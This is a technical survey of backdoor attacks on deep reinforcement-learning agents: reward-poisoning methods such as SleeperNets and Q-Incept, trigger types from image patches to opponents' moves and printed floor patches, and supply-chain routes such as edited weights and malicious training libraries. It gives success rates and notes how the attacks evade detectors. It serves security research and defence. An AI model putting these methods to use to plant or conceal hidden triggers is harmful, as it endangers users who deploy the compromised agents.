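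The evidence on Neural Cleanse has become less favourable. It failed to locate the trigger in Cui and colleagues' Breakout policy, which had a single target action. They had tuned the trigger so that learning the backdoor and learning the game pushed the weights in similar directions, and they believe this made the policy too similar to a clean one. *PolicyGuard* reports an AUROC near 0.5 for Neural Cleanse in one set of tests, against what it calls hard-coded attacks. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen triggered step higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. PolicyCleanse, a defence designed for reinforcement learning, also scored near 0.5 in those tests, so Neural Cleanse's poor result there may not be due to its origin in image classification.

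Chen and colleagues list Neural Cleanse and several other classifier defences as usable when the trigger is a patch in the observation, but consider such methods often insufficient when the trigger is a sequence of another agent's moves. This distinction fits the evidence better than a general claim that classifier defences fail on policies.

The strongest evidence against the general claim comes from the TrojAI competitions, in which research teams had to tell backdoored models from clean ones. The measure was the same, but applied to whole models rather than single steps. The table compares three rounds that used reinforcement-learning policies with two of the five that used classifiers for computer security, both of which proved difficult for the detectors:

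| Round | What the models did | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized Lava World | crossed a grid with lava | 0.989 |
| Colorful Memory | remembered an object and found its match | 0.947 |
| Safety Gymnasium | drove a simulated robot to a target | 0.950 |
| Cyber Network C2 (March 2024) | classified network traffic | 0.814 |
| Cyber Windows PE | classified malware files | 0.721 |

These averages cover only the better detectors, those that passed a quality threshold, and the evaluators had to lower that threshold for these two security rounds to have any results to analyse. One detector did better on security classifiers, reaching 0.951 in a round on PDF malware. Policies were thus easier to check than some classifiers, so whether a model chooses actions or assigns labels does not by itself determine how hard its backdoor is to find. However, the policies were small networks for simple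 simulated tasks, and Reese and colleagues say the teams needed significant work to adapt a technique from one domain to another.

IARPA also gave the teams a training set of models with and without backdoors for developing their detectors. A user who downloads one policy has no such set. Detection was harder for the more capable policies. In Colorful Memory, the detectors correctly classified 95% of the policies with lower clean returns but only 85% of those with higher ones. A publisher who controls the whole training run can keep training until the policy is in the higher-return group.

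## How the hidden behaviour is trained in

Training makes a policy more likely to repeat actions that earned more reward than expected. If the policy can tell two observations apart, it can learn a different action for each. An attacker can therefore add the trigger to a few training observations and change the rewards on those steps. The policy then learns the real task from the untouched steps and the attacker's action from the altered ones.

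In their 2019 TrojDRL attack on Atari agents, Kiourti and colleagues added a small patch to the game image at regular intervals during training. On those steps, they set the reward to +1 if the agent took the target action and to −1 if it took any other action.

The penalty matters as much as the bonus. The training method they attacked strengthens an action according to its advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

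Here Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect after taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the average over all the actions it might take there. In a simple case where we ignore later rewards, the agent takes the target action on half of the triggered steps. If every triggered step earned +1, the average would also be 1 and no action would have an advantage. The agent would learn only that seeing the patch is good. With +1 for the target action and −1 for the rest, the average is 0 and the target action has an advantage of 1.

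Kiourti and colleagues consider two attackers. The strong attacker trains the agent on a client's behalf and can overwrite its actions. He imposes the target action on half of the triggered steps and a different action on the other half, so the agent is certain to experience both. The weak attacker controls only the environment, so he can change observations and rewards but has to wait for the agent to try the target action by itself. In Breakout, the two attacks did almost the same damage.

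To train policies that respond to the trigger with random actions, the attacker imposed a random action on each triggered step and always rewarded it. This took more altered steps than training a single target action, for which 20,000 were enough. The game Crazy Climber, for example, needed 80,000.

### Results game by game

The six games were Breakout, Pong, Q*bert, Space Invaders, Seaquest and Crazy Climber. Kiourti and colleagues plot the scores, and the curves show that the backdoored policies played well without the trigger and badly with it. They also report survival times in Breakout. Without the trigger, the backdoored policies lasted between 621 and 741 steps on average before losing a life, compared with 613 for an ordinary policy. The standard deviations were between 364 and 549 steps, so these averages do not show a difference.

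Cui and colleagues altered only 0.002% to 0.003% of the training steps when they compared TrojDRL with BadRL, and they give figures for four of the games. The table shows clean performance as a share of an ordinary policy's return, and loss relative to an ordinary policy.

| Game | Method | Clean performance | Loss of return under the trigger | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | TrojDRL | 99% | 88% | 99% |
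| | BadRL | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Breakout | TrojDRL | 95% | 3% | 27% |
| | BadRL | 100% | 85% | 100% |
| Q*bert | TrojDRL | 78% | 5% | 35% |
| | BadRL | 94% | 76% | 100% |
| Space Invaders | TrojDRL | 95% | 33% | 16% |
| | BadRL | 99% | 76% | 100% |

TrojDRL's poor results here are probably due mainly to the small budget. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) tested the weak version of TrojDRL with a budget of 0.03%, close to the original 0.025%. The attack success rate was 99.8% on Breakout and 98.4% on Q*bert, with almost no loss of clean performance.

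### Why a fixed reward can fail

In most tasks an action also has consequences after the current step, and these can outweigh the attacker's reward. Suppose that the agent sees the trigger and has two options. The target action earns +1 and leads nowhere. The other action earns −1 and leads to a state worth 10. With γ = 0.9, the returns are:

| Action | Reward | Discounted value of the next state | Return |
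|---|---|---|---|
| Target | +1 | 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 1 |
| Other | −1 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 8 |

The agent learns to ignore the trigger because that is the better choice even with the attacker's rewards. In this example, the attacker could prevent this with a reward of ±5, since the target action would then be worth 5 and the other 4. But the reward needed increases with the future reward the agent gives up by taking the target action. If ordinary rewards go up to 1 and γ is 0.99, a state can be worth as much as 100, and the fixed reward would have to exceed 49.5.

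Rathbun and colleagues prove that no fixed attacker reward works for every task. In one of their counterexamples, the action that keeps the agent alive lets it earn reward indefinitely, which outweighs the attacker's one-time reward if the discount factor γ is high enough.

In another counterexample, the attacker's bonus leads the agent to perform worse on the clean task. The agent can reach its goal by a fast path or a slow one, and the fast path is better without the attack. But each extra step is another chance to see the trigger and collect the bonus, so the slow path becomes the better choice once the discount factor γ exceeds 1 − β, where β is the share of steps the attacker alters. At TrojDRL's rate of 0.025%, γ would have to be above 0.99975, but at a rate of 10% it would only have to be above 0.9, so this problem mostly affects attackers who alter many steps.

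In experiments on Car Racing, a simulated driving game, a larger fixed reward made the weak version of TrojDRL succeed more often, but the policy lost more of its clean return. With a reward of 5, the policy kept 96% of its clean return and the attack success rate was 18%. With a reward of 10, the success rate rose to 73%, but the policy kept 27% of its clean return.

### Rewards that depend on the future

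SleeperNets, the attack that Rathbun and colleagues propose instead, removes the future from the agent's decision. On a triggered step, the reward is

r = 1[a = a⁺] − γV(s′)

where the first term is 1 if the agent took the target action a⁺ and 0 otherwise, and V(s′) is the value of the state that comes next. The return from the step is this reward plus γV(s′), so the two future terms cancel:

| Action | Reward | Discounted value of the next state | Return |
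|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Other | 0 − 9 = −9 | 9 | 0 |

The target action is now better by 1, however much the agent gives up by taking it. The attacker also adjusts the reward on the step before the trigger, so that a possible trigger doesn't change how attractive ordinary states are. This removes the incentive to take the slow path.

The attacker doesn't know V(s′) exactly, so he waits until an episode is over and estimates it by adding up the discounted rewards that followed each step. He then alters the recording before the agent learns from it. In TrojDRL, by contrast, the attacker has to choose his changes during the episode, before he can see how it turns out.

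The theorems in *SleeperNets* have two parts:

- A policy is optimal on triggered observations in the altered task if and only if it always takes the target action there.
- A policy is optimal on clean observations in the altered task if and only if it is optimal in the original task.

An algorithm that finds the best policy for the altered task will produce a backdoor that always works and doesn't reduce clean performance. The proof assumes that triggered observations never occur naturally, that each one corresponds to exactly one clean observation, and that the attacker knows the true values. Neural networks also aren't guaranteed to find the best policy. The result is best read as a proof that a reliable backdoor need not conflict with good clean performance, and experiments are needed to measure how close real training comes to achieving both.

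Rathbun and colleagues tested this on six tasks, with three training runs for each. The table reports the best setting of each attack, and clean performance is capped at 100%.

| Task | Success, SleeperNets | Success, TrojDRL (weak) | Clean performance, SleeperNets | Clean performance, TrojDRL (weak) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway Merge (driving) | 100% | 57.2% | 99.0% | 91.4% |
| Safety Car (robot navigation) | 100% | 86.7% | 96.5% | 81.3% |
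| Bitcoin trading | 100% | 97.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Car Racing | 100% | 73.0% | 97.0% | 26.6% |
| Breakout | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 97.7% |
| Q*bert | 100% | 98.4% | 100% | 100% |

The differences are small on the two Atari games and large on the driving tasks, so fixed rewards would have seemed good enough if only Atari had been tested.

Without the γV(s′) term on triggered steps, SleeperNets still had a 100% success rate on Breakout and Safety Car, but its success rate on Car Racing fell to 22%. The future-value term therefore seems to matter mainly where one wrong action loses a lot of reward, as the worked example would suggest.

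The SleeperNets attack required altering very few training steps. When the attacker stopped tampering whenever the attack's success rate reached 100%, the altered share of steps fell to 0.001% on Breakout and 0.0006% on the trading task.

### Keeping rewards in their normal range

The reward of −9 in the example is a weakness if someone other than the attacker runs the training. Many training programs clip rewards to a fixed range. If the range is −1 to 1, clipping turns −9 back into −1, and the agent ignores the trigger again. The trainer could also flag any reward that the task cannot produce. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) reports that TrojDRL and SleeperNets produced rewards between −5 and +6 in Q*bert, where the normal range is 0 to 1.

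An attacker who keeps rewards within the normal range provably cannot succeed in every task by changing rewards alone. The counterexample in the proof has the same structure as the fork in the toy task. The attacker can give the dead end a reward of at most 1, while the other action is worth 9 at γ = 0.9. Forcing the agent to take the target action does not help either, because it changes how often the agent experiences the dead end but not its value.

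In adversarial inception, the attacker falsifies the record of what the agent did. After an episode, he picks a step where the agent took a good action, adds the trigger to the recorded observation, and replaces the recorded action with the target action. The agent then learns as if the target action had led to the good outcome.

In the worked example, suppose the agent took the other action and reached the state worth 10. The altered record credits the target action with a reward of 1 and a future worth 9, for a total of 10. The other action has a reward of −1 and the same future, for a total of 8. Both rewards are within the normal range, and the agent now prefers the target action. When someone shows it the trigger after deployment, the agent takes that action, whose real outcome is worth nothing.

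Rathbun and colleagues prove guarantees similar to those of SleeperNets for an idealised version in which the attacker always knows the best action. Q-Incept, the practical version, estimates it with a second network trained on the agent's own experience. They compared the three attacks on seven tasks, with rewards held to the normal range and five training runs each:

| Task | Steps altered | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
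|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Safety Car | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |
| CAGE-2 (network defence) | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Highway Merge | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

The figures are attack success rates. Breakout was again the easiest task, probably because the player can stand still for many steps without harm. In Frogger, a single move down at the wrong moment can end the attempt, so the target action is much harder to teach.

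Q-Incept's success depends mostly on the false record. Without it, the attack's success rate on CAGE-2 stayed below 5%. The false record may also make policies perform worse when the trigger is absent. On Pacman, Q-Incept's policies averaged 583 without the trigger, while those of the two attacks that mostly failed averaged 666 and 671. The scores varied too much between runs to be sure that the difference is real.

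Restricting rewards to the normal range can make an attack much less effective. On the Highway Merge task, SleeperNets had a success rate of 100% with a budget of 0.5% and no limit on rewards, but only 1.5% with rewards in the normal range and a budget 20 times as large. Rathbun and colleagues point out that this task has only positive rewards, so the attacker cannot punish the agent for ignoring the trigger, and that a crash ends the episode immediately.

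### Altering only the critical moments

BadRL reduces the number of altered steps by choosing them carefully. As when they choose moments to show the trigger at deployment, Cui and colleagues pick the states where taking the target action a† would cost the agent most. They call this cost the attack value:

attack value = Q*(s, best action) − Q*(s, a†)

Q* is the return from an action if the agent plays optimally afterwards. The attacker needs a simulator of the task to estimate the attack value, and an outsider may not have one if the task is proprietary.

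Going by the worked example, a small fixed reward should work least well in the states with the highest attack values. BadRL gives the target action the smallest positive reward that occurs in the task, and other actions the negative of that reward. It still had a 100% success rate on all four Atari games, but much of that success seems to come from the trigger, which Cui and colleagues had tuned to the game. When they tuned it in a different way, the success rate on Breakout was 0.4%.

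In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun and colleagues tested BadRL with a hand-drawn trigger and reported success rates of 99% on Breakout, 47% on Q*bert and 0.2% on Highway Merge. They attribute the Highway Merge result to the task having very few critical states, so the agent rarely saw the trigger in training. Choosing critical moments therefore reduces the number of steps that must be altered in some tasks, but in others it leaves the agent too few examples to learn from.

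### Several triggers and continuous actions

All of these attacks require the attacker to choose the reward size or other settings for each task. In *UNIDOOR*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried a range of fixed rewards on 38 backdoors in six simple control tasks and found that no single reward worked for all of them. A larger reward made the backdoor more reliable but reduced clean performance.

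UNIDOOR adjusts the backdoor reward during training. It tracks both clean performance and the attack success rate, raising the reward if the backdoor falls behind and lowering it if the real task does. It introduces the trigger only after the agent has made some progress on the real task, because a backdoor is usually simpler to learn and might otherwise dominate early training.

Continuous actions give the attacker little chance to reward the target action. An agent choosing among a handful of buttons on a game controller will eventually press the target one by chance. But a robot joint can receive any force within a range, and the agent will almost never try the exact value the attacker wants. Ma and colleagues conclude that the attacker has to write the target action into the training record directly, with a little random variation.

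The experiments covered 53 backdoors in 11 tasks, from balancing a pole to simulated running. To isolate the effect of the reward, they used only the reward rules from earlier attacks, so the following table does not compare complete methods. Each pair of numbers gives clean performance, then attack success rate.

| Reward rule | One trigger | Several triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest positive reward in the task (BadRL) | 98% / 30% | 99% / 27% |
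| +1 or −1 (TrojDRL) | 91% / 58% | 94% / 53% |
| Bonus of 10 | 75% / 74% | 83% / 66% |
| Adjusted during training (UNIDOOR) | 94% / 85% | 96% / 68% |

The three fixed rules show the trade-off, and UNIDOOR avoids much of it. With several triggers, each tied to its own action, an attacker could in principle steer the agent rather than just disrupt it. However, success rates varied widely around the averages. On Reacher, a simulated robot arm, the success rate with several triggers was 92%. On WorldCom, a game for several agents, it was 98% with one trigger and 5% with several under one of the two training methods.

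### What still constrains a publisher

The attackers in these papers mostly interfere with someone else's training. In *SleeperNets*, the attacker has broken into the victim's training system, and in the inception paper he must also keep rewards in their normal range. A publisher can set the rewards, choose how many steps to alter, and switch off clipping. The reported success rates therefore show what is possible with less access than a publisher has, and the failures under tight limits are weak evidence of what a publisher could do. Rathbun and colleagues warn of malicious trainers who put backdoors in their own agents, and call for new ways to audit those agents.

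Averages over several runs also understate what a publisher can do, because he needs only one good policy. Suppose that one training run in five produced a reliable backdoor. Ten runs would have an 89% chance of producing at least one. A run took about 2.4 hours on the four-GPU machine that Kiourti and colleagues used, so ten would take a day. A publisher can also train a network without rewards by having it imitate two ready-made policies, as Wang and colleagues did.

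A publisher who plants a backdoor still needs the policy to perform well when the trigger is absent. On Highway Merge, TrojDRL reached a success rate above 90% only when it altered 2.5% of the steps, which reduced the return by 11%. But SleeperNets kept at least 96.5% of the clean return on every task in its main comparison, which suggests that most of the loss comes from crude rewards rather than from the backdoor. A publisher can measure both the success rate and the clean return during training and adjust, as UNIDOOR does automatically.

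The conflict is harder to avoid if the trigger also occurs in ordinary operation. A policy without memory cannot respond to the same observation in two ways, so it must sometimes misbehave without an attacker or sometimes ignore the trigger. Rathbun and colleagues say the attack can still succeed if such observations are rare enough in training.

A backdoor that works reliably may still do little harm. In the trading task, the target action was to bet everything on a fall in the price of bitcoin, and SleeperNets made the agent do so every time the trigger appeared. But the agent could reverse the trade the next day, so it risked only one day's change in price. A publisher who wants to cause serious damage needs a target action that the agent cannot undo, or a trigger that the publisher can keep showing to the agent.

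## What can serve as a trigger

An attacker who has published a backdoored policy still has to present the trigger to the deployed agent, and some triggers require far more access than others. For those that require the most, he has to alter data before it reaches the policy. For others, he only has to rearrange objects, send ordinary requests, take part in a game or lay a printed sheet on the floor. *BehaviorGuard* distinguishes instant triggers, which fit into one time step, from sequential ones, which span several.

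### Foreign marks in the input

In most experiments the trigger is something the task never produces, such as a small patch on an Atari screen. Ashcraft and Karra (2021) call this a simple trigger in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*. They greyed out the top left corner of the screen in Boxing, an Atari game in which two boxers score points by landing punches. Their backdoored agent averaged 52 points without the grey corner and −60 with it.

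A trigger can also be a change to game state that the agent receives as a list of numbers. In *The TrojAI Software Framework*, Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley (2020) trained a Boxing agent that received the clock, the scores and both boxers' positions over four time steps. The trigger added 100 to the numbers in the game's memory and subtracted 256 from any result above 255, so 200 became 44. During training, eight copies of the game ran normally, while two others applied the trigger and multiplied all rewards by −1, which taught the agent to lose when the trigger was present. Over 100 games, the agent averaged 52.22 points in the clean environment and −62.69 in the triggered one.

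An agent without a backdoor would also play badly on scrambled numbers. Karra and colleagues do not report how badly, but it would probably finish near zero, whereas the backdoored agent lost heavily. The clean score is harder to judge because they chose the 50-point threshold for success themselves and give no score for an agent without a backdoor. The backdoor's effect on clean performance is therefore unknown.

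Scrambling the whole input did little more damage than marking a corner of it. In a variant by Ashcraft and Karra that multiplied the input's numbers by ten, the triggered score was −66. An attacker can also use a value that the task ignores. Bharti and colleagues chose an unused byte of the game's memory, so a person watching the screen would see nothing odd.

A single false sensor reading can trigger a backdoor in a robot's policy. *Angel or Demon* (2026) gives examples from simulated control tasks. In one, the motion sensor of a two-legged walker reports the highest possible speed of rotation. In another, the contact sensor on a lunar lander's left leg reports 0, meaning no contact with the ground. That reading is normal while the lander is in the air, so a backdoor tied to it alone would be hard to keep dormant.

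Ma and colleagues made agents fail in six simple control tasks by keeping the trigger active throughout. The agent failed every time in Acrobot, where it must swing up a two-part pendulum. In another task, the average score fell from 238 to −859, far below a random policy's average.

To use any of these triggers, an attacker needs access to the image feed, the memory or a sensor. *Angel or Demon* cites earlier research on attacks against such sensors, but making a sensor report a chosen value is harder than disturbing it. The attack by Wei and colleagues, which disturbs the environment instead of the input, requires a comparable intrusion. Foreign marks are also the easiest triggers to detect automatically, because they differ from everything in a clean recording.

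### Ordinary things in a chosen arrangement

Ashcraft and Karra call a trigger in-distribution if its pattern belongs to Ω, the set of all observations the environment can produce, and simple if it does not. In Breakout, for example, an in-distribution trigger could be the ball with a preset position, speed and direction.

A test of the idea used a lava grid like the one in the TrojAI competitions. A "river" of lava with one gap crosses the grid, which also has an extra line of three lava squares. The trigger occurs when this line meets the river to form a cross or a T. The backdoored agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 episodes without the trigger, and walked into the lava of the cross in 94 of 100 episodes where it observed the trigger. The cross was made of the same kinds of squares that the agent met in every episode, so only their arrangement distinguished the trigger.

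*BLAST* (2025) describes a less artificial example, an earlier attack on policies that control traffic congestion. The trigger was a particular combination of vehicle positions and speeds, which made the policy brake in a way that could cause a crash or a jam. Wang and colleagues note that the attacker needs only to speed up or slow down his own vehicle to activate the backdoor. Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues have since built in-distribution backdoors in four environments to help research on defences, in *Backdoors in DRL* (2025).

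An ordinary arrangement used as a trigger can occur by accident, which is a drawback for the attacker. In Pursuit, a game in which several agents have to surround a fleeing one, Ashcraft and Karra retrained one pursuer to stop when it saw that it was one step away from completing the circle. The pursuer learned this well, but every successful chase passes through that position, so a user would see the agent fail in the first clean test.

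Vyas and colleagues therefore require an in-distribution trigger to be rare and under the attacker's control, as IARPA does for triggers in general. Their trigger in Breakout is a missing tile in the wall at the top of the screen. Tiles disappear constantly during play, but Vyas and colleagues say the game's mechanics would not in practice produce this particular gap. Strictly, the gap is therefore outside Ω, which makes it a simple trigger that looks like part of the normal game. This suits the attacker because the backdoor won't go off by accident and the trigger still gets past the filter that Bharti and colleagues propose. But the attacker has to edit the image to create the gap, which takes the same access as adding a grey square.

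Of the three TrojAI reinforcement-learning rounds, competitors did best on the one whose trigger was a lava cross, which is in-distribution. Ashcraft and Karra expected in-distribution triggers to be harder to detect, because detection methods usually look for anomalies. That is plausible for a defender who examines observations, but it did not hold for the competitors, who examined whole models and had labelled examples to learn from.

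### Patterns over time

A policy with memory can respond to a pattern that no single observation contains. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used an LSTM, a type of network that carries a summary of earlier inputs from one step to the next. Their trigger is a set of conditions on how successive readings differ. In one example, four readings d₁ to d₄ must satisfy

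d₁ − d₂ < 0.01 and d₂ − d₃ > 0.4

together with a further condition that involves d₄. The readings 0.42, 0.47, 0.05 and 0.17 meet all of them. An earlier stretch of the same series, 0.21, 0.83, 0.42 and 0.47, meets the two conditions shown but fails the third.

Yu and colleagues tested the attack in a simulated cloud service where the policy assigned each of 1,000 incoming jobs to one of ten virtual machines. Customers submit the jobs, so an attacker with an ordinary account could submit a series that follows the pattern. After each trigger in training, the researchers replaced the reward r with 1 − r for a set period of at most ten steps, so the policy learned to assign jobs badly for that long and then return to normal. The average attack success rate was 97.5%, and average accuracy on clean data was 97.8%.

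In a real service, other customers' jobs could arrive between the attacker's and break the pattern. They could also form the pattern by chance. At the simulated service's rate of 10 to 30 jobs per second, a pattern that occurs by chance once in a million jobs would appear roughly one to three times a day.

Memory also lets a brief trigger have a lasting effect. In *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models* (2019), the trigger appears at one random step of a training episode, and the attacker's rewards replace the real ones from then on. Yu and colleagues object that permanent misbehaviour exposes the attack, so they limit how long the misbehaviour lasts.

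### Another agent's moves

An attacker who takes part in the same task as the victim can use their own moves as the trigger, without access to the victim's inputs. Wang and colleagues demonstrated this in *BACKDOORL* with pairs of simulated bodies, either humanoids with 17 joints or four-legged "ants" with 8. The trigger was the opponent standing still for several steps. The researchers chose it because it is less conspicuous than a strange movement but still differs from normal play.

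They built the victim in four stages:

1. They took a policy that plays to win.
2. They trained a second policy to lose quickly. Its reward on each step was c − R, where R is the ordinary reward and c is a negative constant. Subtracting R rewards losing, and c penalises every extra step.
3. They wrote a program that follows the winning policy until the opponent gives the signal and the losing policy afterwards. They recorded its games against an opponent that sometimes gave the signal.
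4. They trained a single LSTM to reproduce the recorded actions.

The program from the third stage already works as a backdoored agent, but anyone who read it would find the switch. The LSTM contains only weights, with no explicit switch to find. The recordings leave out the program's stored value for whether the signal has occurred, so the network has to learn to recognise the signal from the opponent's movements.

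Losing quickly matters because the network's memory of the signal fades. In one of the humanoid games, the losing policy lost in 54 steps on average, compared with 110 for an agent that did nothing.

The agents played three games. In Run to Goal, the first agent to reach its finish line wins. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to get past a blocker. In Sumo, an agent wins if it has touched its opponent and is still standing when the opponent falls. The table gives the victim's results, and the remaining matches were ties.

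| Game | Wins, honest agent | Wins, no trigger | Wins, trigger | Losses, no trigger | Losses, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 51.0% | 49.9% | 23.8% | 45.0% | 73.8% |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 47.4% | 47.1% | 9.9% | 52.2% | 20.8% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.5% | 49.9% | 17.0% | 50.1% | 83.0% |
| Sumo | 35.5% | 28.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 34.4% |

The trigger lowered the victim's win rate in every game, by 17 to 37 percentage points, but this did not always help the opponent. In Run to Goal with humanoids, the opponent won only 20.8% of triggered games, compared with 52.2% when it played normally, and 69% of triggered games ended in a tie. An attacker who wanted to win that game would have done better without the backdoor. This may be partly because the opponent wastes time by standing still. A victim without a backdoor should benefit from that pause, so the drop in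 the victim's win rate may understate the backdoor's effect.

When the trigger was absent, the backdoored agent performed as well as an agent without a backdoor in three of the four cases. In the fourth, Sumo, its win rate was 7 percentage points lower, a gap that chance would rarely produce over 1,000 games.

A longer signal works better but is easier to notice. In You Shall Not Pass, the victim won 27.8% of games after a 5-step signal, 19.9% after 10 steps and none after 30. Most games in a sample of 500 lasted 60 to 70 steps, so a 30-step pause takes up nearly half a game. Wang and colleagues say the human eye could not make out the trigger, but this is more plausible for 5 steps than for 30. Other signals also worked, and the victim again won no games of You Shall Not Pass when the opponent bent its left arm instead of pausing.

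Here the publisher trains the victim, but *BehaviorGuard* also mentions an attack that plants a backdoor through pretrained agents the victim interacts with.

### A printed patch and a real robot

An attacker can use a printed patch by placing it within the camera's view, without access to software or a part in the task. But many robots combine the camera with other sensors, which a picture on the floor does not affect. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* examines this problem on a TurtleBot3 that receives an 84 × 84 pixel camera image and 36 distance readings from a LiDAR, a laser scanner. The robot had to reach a goal indoors without hitting fixed obstacles. When the patch came into view, the backdoored policy was meant to turn left, turn right, drive straight on or stop.

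The policy receives different LiDAR readings each time it sees the same patch, so a backdoor trained on one fixed combination of patch and readings may not respond. The study's method, DGBA, varies the patch during training. An image generator produces many versions, and the training program randomly changes their size, angle and brightness and covers parts of some. The attacker then prints one version and lays it on the floor.

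All policies learned in a simulator before they were tested on the real robot. PPO and TRPO are two common training algorithms. "Clean" is the share of trials in which the robot reached the goal with no patch present, and "attack" is the share in which it carried out the attacker's manoeuvre after seeing the patch.

| Method | PPO, clean | PPO, attack | TRPO, clean | TRPO, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
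| No backdoor | 91.1% | not given | 93.4% | not given |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% | 82.5% | 43.9% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% | 88.2% | 46.5% |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% | 87.9% | 11.9% |
| DGBA | 89.1% | 83.5% | 90.7% | 76.3% |

SleeperNets had succeeded on every triggered step in six simulated tasks, but it came last on the robot. The comparison may be unfair, because SleeperNets works by changing rewards and the study assumes an attacker who cannot do that. DGBA also adjusts the network directly towards the attacker's manoeuvre, which an attacker who could only tamper with training data could not do. A publisher can do it easily, so DGBA's figures are relevant to downloaded policies even if the ranking is not.

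The attack rates also lack a baseline. A policy without a backdoor turns or drives straight as part of its normal task, and the results do not show how often it would do either in front of the patch.

Small errors in the trigger do not seem to be why attacks fail outside simulation. *BAFFLE* (2022) added random noise to the triggers' pixel values or sensor readings in four tasks, and performance under the trigger recovered by only 0.6% on average. A real camera introduces much larger changes, since the patch appears at different distances and angles and in different light. DGBA's success rate under PPO fell from 83.5% to 43.4% with one fixed patch instead of many versions, and to 56.7% without the random changes to the patch.

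*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* attributes the failure of fixed patches mainly to the LiDAR readings that the attacker cannot control. But none of its comparisons removes the LiDAR, so the varying camera image could explain much of the drop. The choice of training steps also mattered, with a success rate of 51.6% when the attacker poisoned random steps instead of those with the most influence on learning.

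The tests cover one model of robot and one navigation task. The patch takes up just under 4% of the camera image. Anyone in the room could see it, but a person who did not know about the backdoor would have little reason to pick it up.

### Access and results compared

The best results for each kind of trigger use different measures, so they cannot be ranked against each other. Only the printed patch was tested on a physical machine.

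| Trigger | What the attacker must control | Best measured result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch in the image | The image feed | Target action on 99% to 100% of triggered steps in Atari games | Kiourti and colleagues |
| Altered input values | The agent's memory or a sensor | Boxing score of −66, compared with 52 without the trigger | Ashcraft and Karra |
| Changed response of the environment | A motor or other part of the system | Return of 1.27 in a gridworld, compared with 13.49 | Wei and colleagues |
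| Arrangement of ordinary objects | The position of those objects | Agent walked into the lava in 94 of 100 gridworld episodes | Ashcraft and Karra |
| Pattern over several observations | A series of inputs, such as job requests | 97.5% attack success in simulated job scheduling | Yu and colleagues |
| Another agent's moves | A participant in the same task | No wins in You Shall Not Pass, compared with 49.9% | Wang and colleagues |
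| Printed patch | A spot within the camera's view | 89.4% attack success on a TurtleBot3, with clean success down to 81.6% | *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* |

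## Other ways into the supply chain

A user can end up with a backdoored policy even if the original publisher is honest or she trains the policy herself, because every agent depends on things other people supply. Its developers download code and often a pretrained checkpoint, add libraries and a simulator, train the network, save the weights to a file, and upload or install it.

In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas and colleagues describe these stages using SLSA, a framework for threats to software supply chains. They define the point of infection as the earliest stage that an attacker has compromised. If a malicious library plants a backdoor during training, the point of infection is the earlier stage when the developer added the library.

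Where a backdoor enters the supply chain determines how a user can remove it. Retraining from scratch removes a backdoor that exists only in the weights, but it does not help if the user keeps using a malicious library or simulator.

### Edited weights

Anyone who can download a clean policy can alter it and upload the result under a similar name. Vyas and colleagues designed the InfrectroRL attack for this situation. It changes one neuron in each layer so that these neurons stay inactive unless a small part of the observation matches the trigger. When it matches, they pass on a signal that grows from layer to layer until the target action scores higher than all others.

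The attacker needs only the policy file, not the training data, because he edits the policy without retraining it. The edit takes minutes on a graphics card.

On six Atari games, the edited policies took the target action on 99.25% to 100% of triggered steps and lost between 73% and 100% of their return. Without the trigger, they matched an ordinary policy's return on Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, and reached 94% of it on Beam Rider, 87% on Seaquest and 85% on Q*bert.

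On clean observations, an edited policy plays like the original with the switch neurons removed, so its score falls if those neurons contributed to the original's score. Vyas and colleagues prove an upper limit on this loss, but only for networks with a single hidden layer and neurons whose output is bounded. The attack targets deeper networks whose neurons have no upper bound on their output, so the measured scores are better evidence of the loss than the theorem.

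The switch responds only to values very close to the chosen pattern. This keeps it from going off by accident, but it probably also forces the attacker to write the pattern directly into the image feed, because a printed copy would look different to a camera at different distances and in different light.

InfrectroRL got past two published detectors, but a user who has both the edited file and the clean original can expose it by comparing them byte by byte. This check is impossible when the publisher built in the backdoor, because there is no clean original. The user also has to know that an original exists, and the uploader of a lookalike has no reason to mention it.

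### Training libraries

Vyas and colleagues' other attack, TrojanentRL, hides in the rollout buffer, the part of a training library that stores the agent's recent experience and passes it to the learning algorithm. The malicious version alters observations and rewards when there is a white mark in the corner of the image. Anyone who trains with the compromised library gets a backdoored policy, even if they start from random weights.

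The results are uneven. The last column gives TrojDRL's success rates for comparison.

| Game | Clean performance | Loss of return | Attack success rate | Attack success rate, TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100% | 100% | 97.2% | 98.9% |
| Seaquest | 75.8% | 98.7% | 96.7% | 99.5% |
| Beam Rider | 91.3% | 92.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Q*bert | 89.5% | 70.9% | 31.3% | 32.9% |
| Breakout | 97.8% | 40.8% | 29.9% | 26.9% |
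| Space Invaders | 98.0% | 77.9% | 23.5% | 26.8% |

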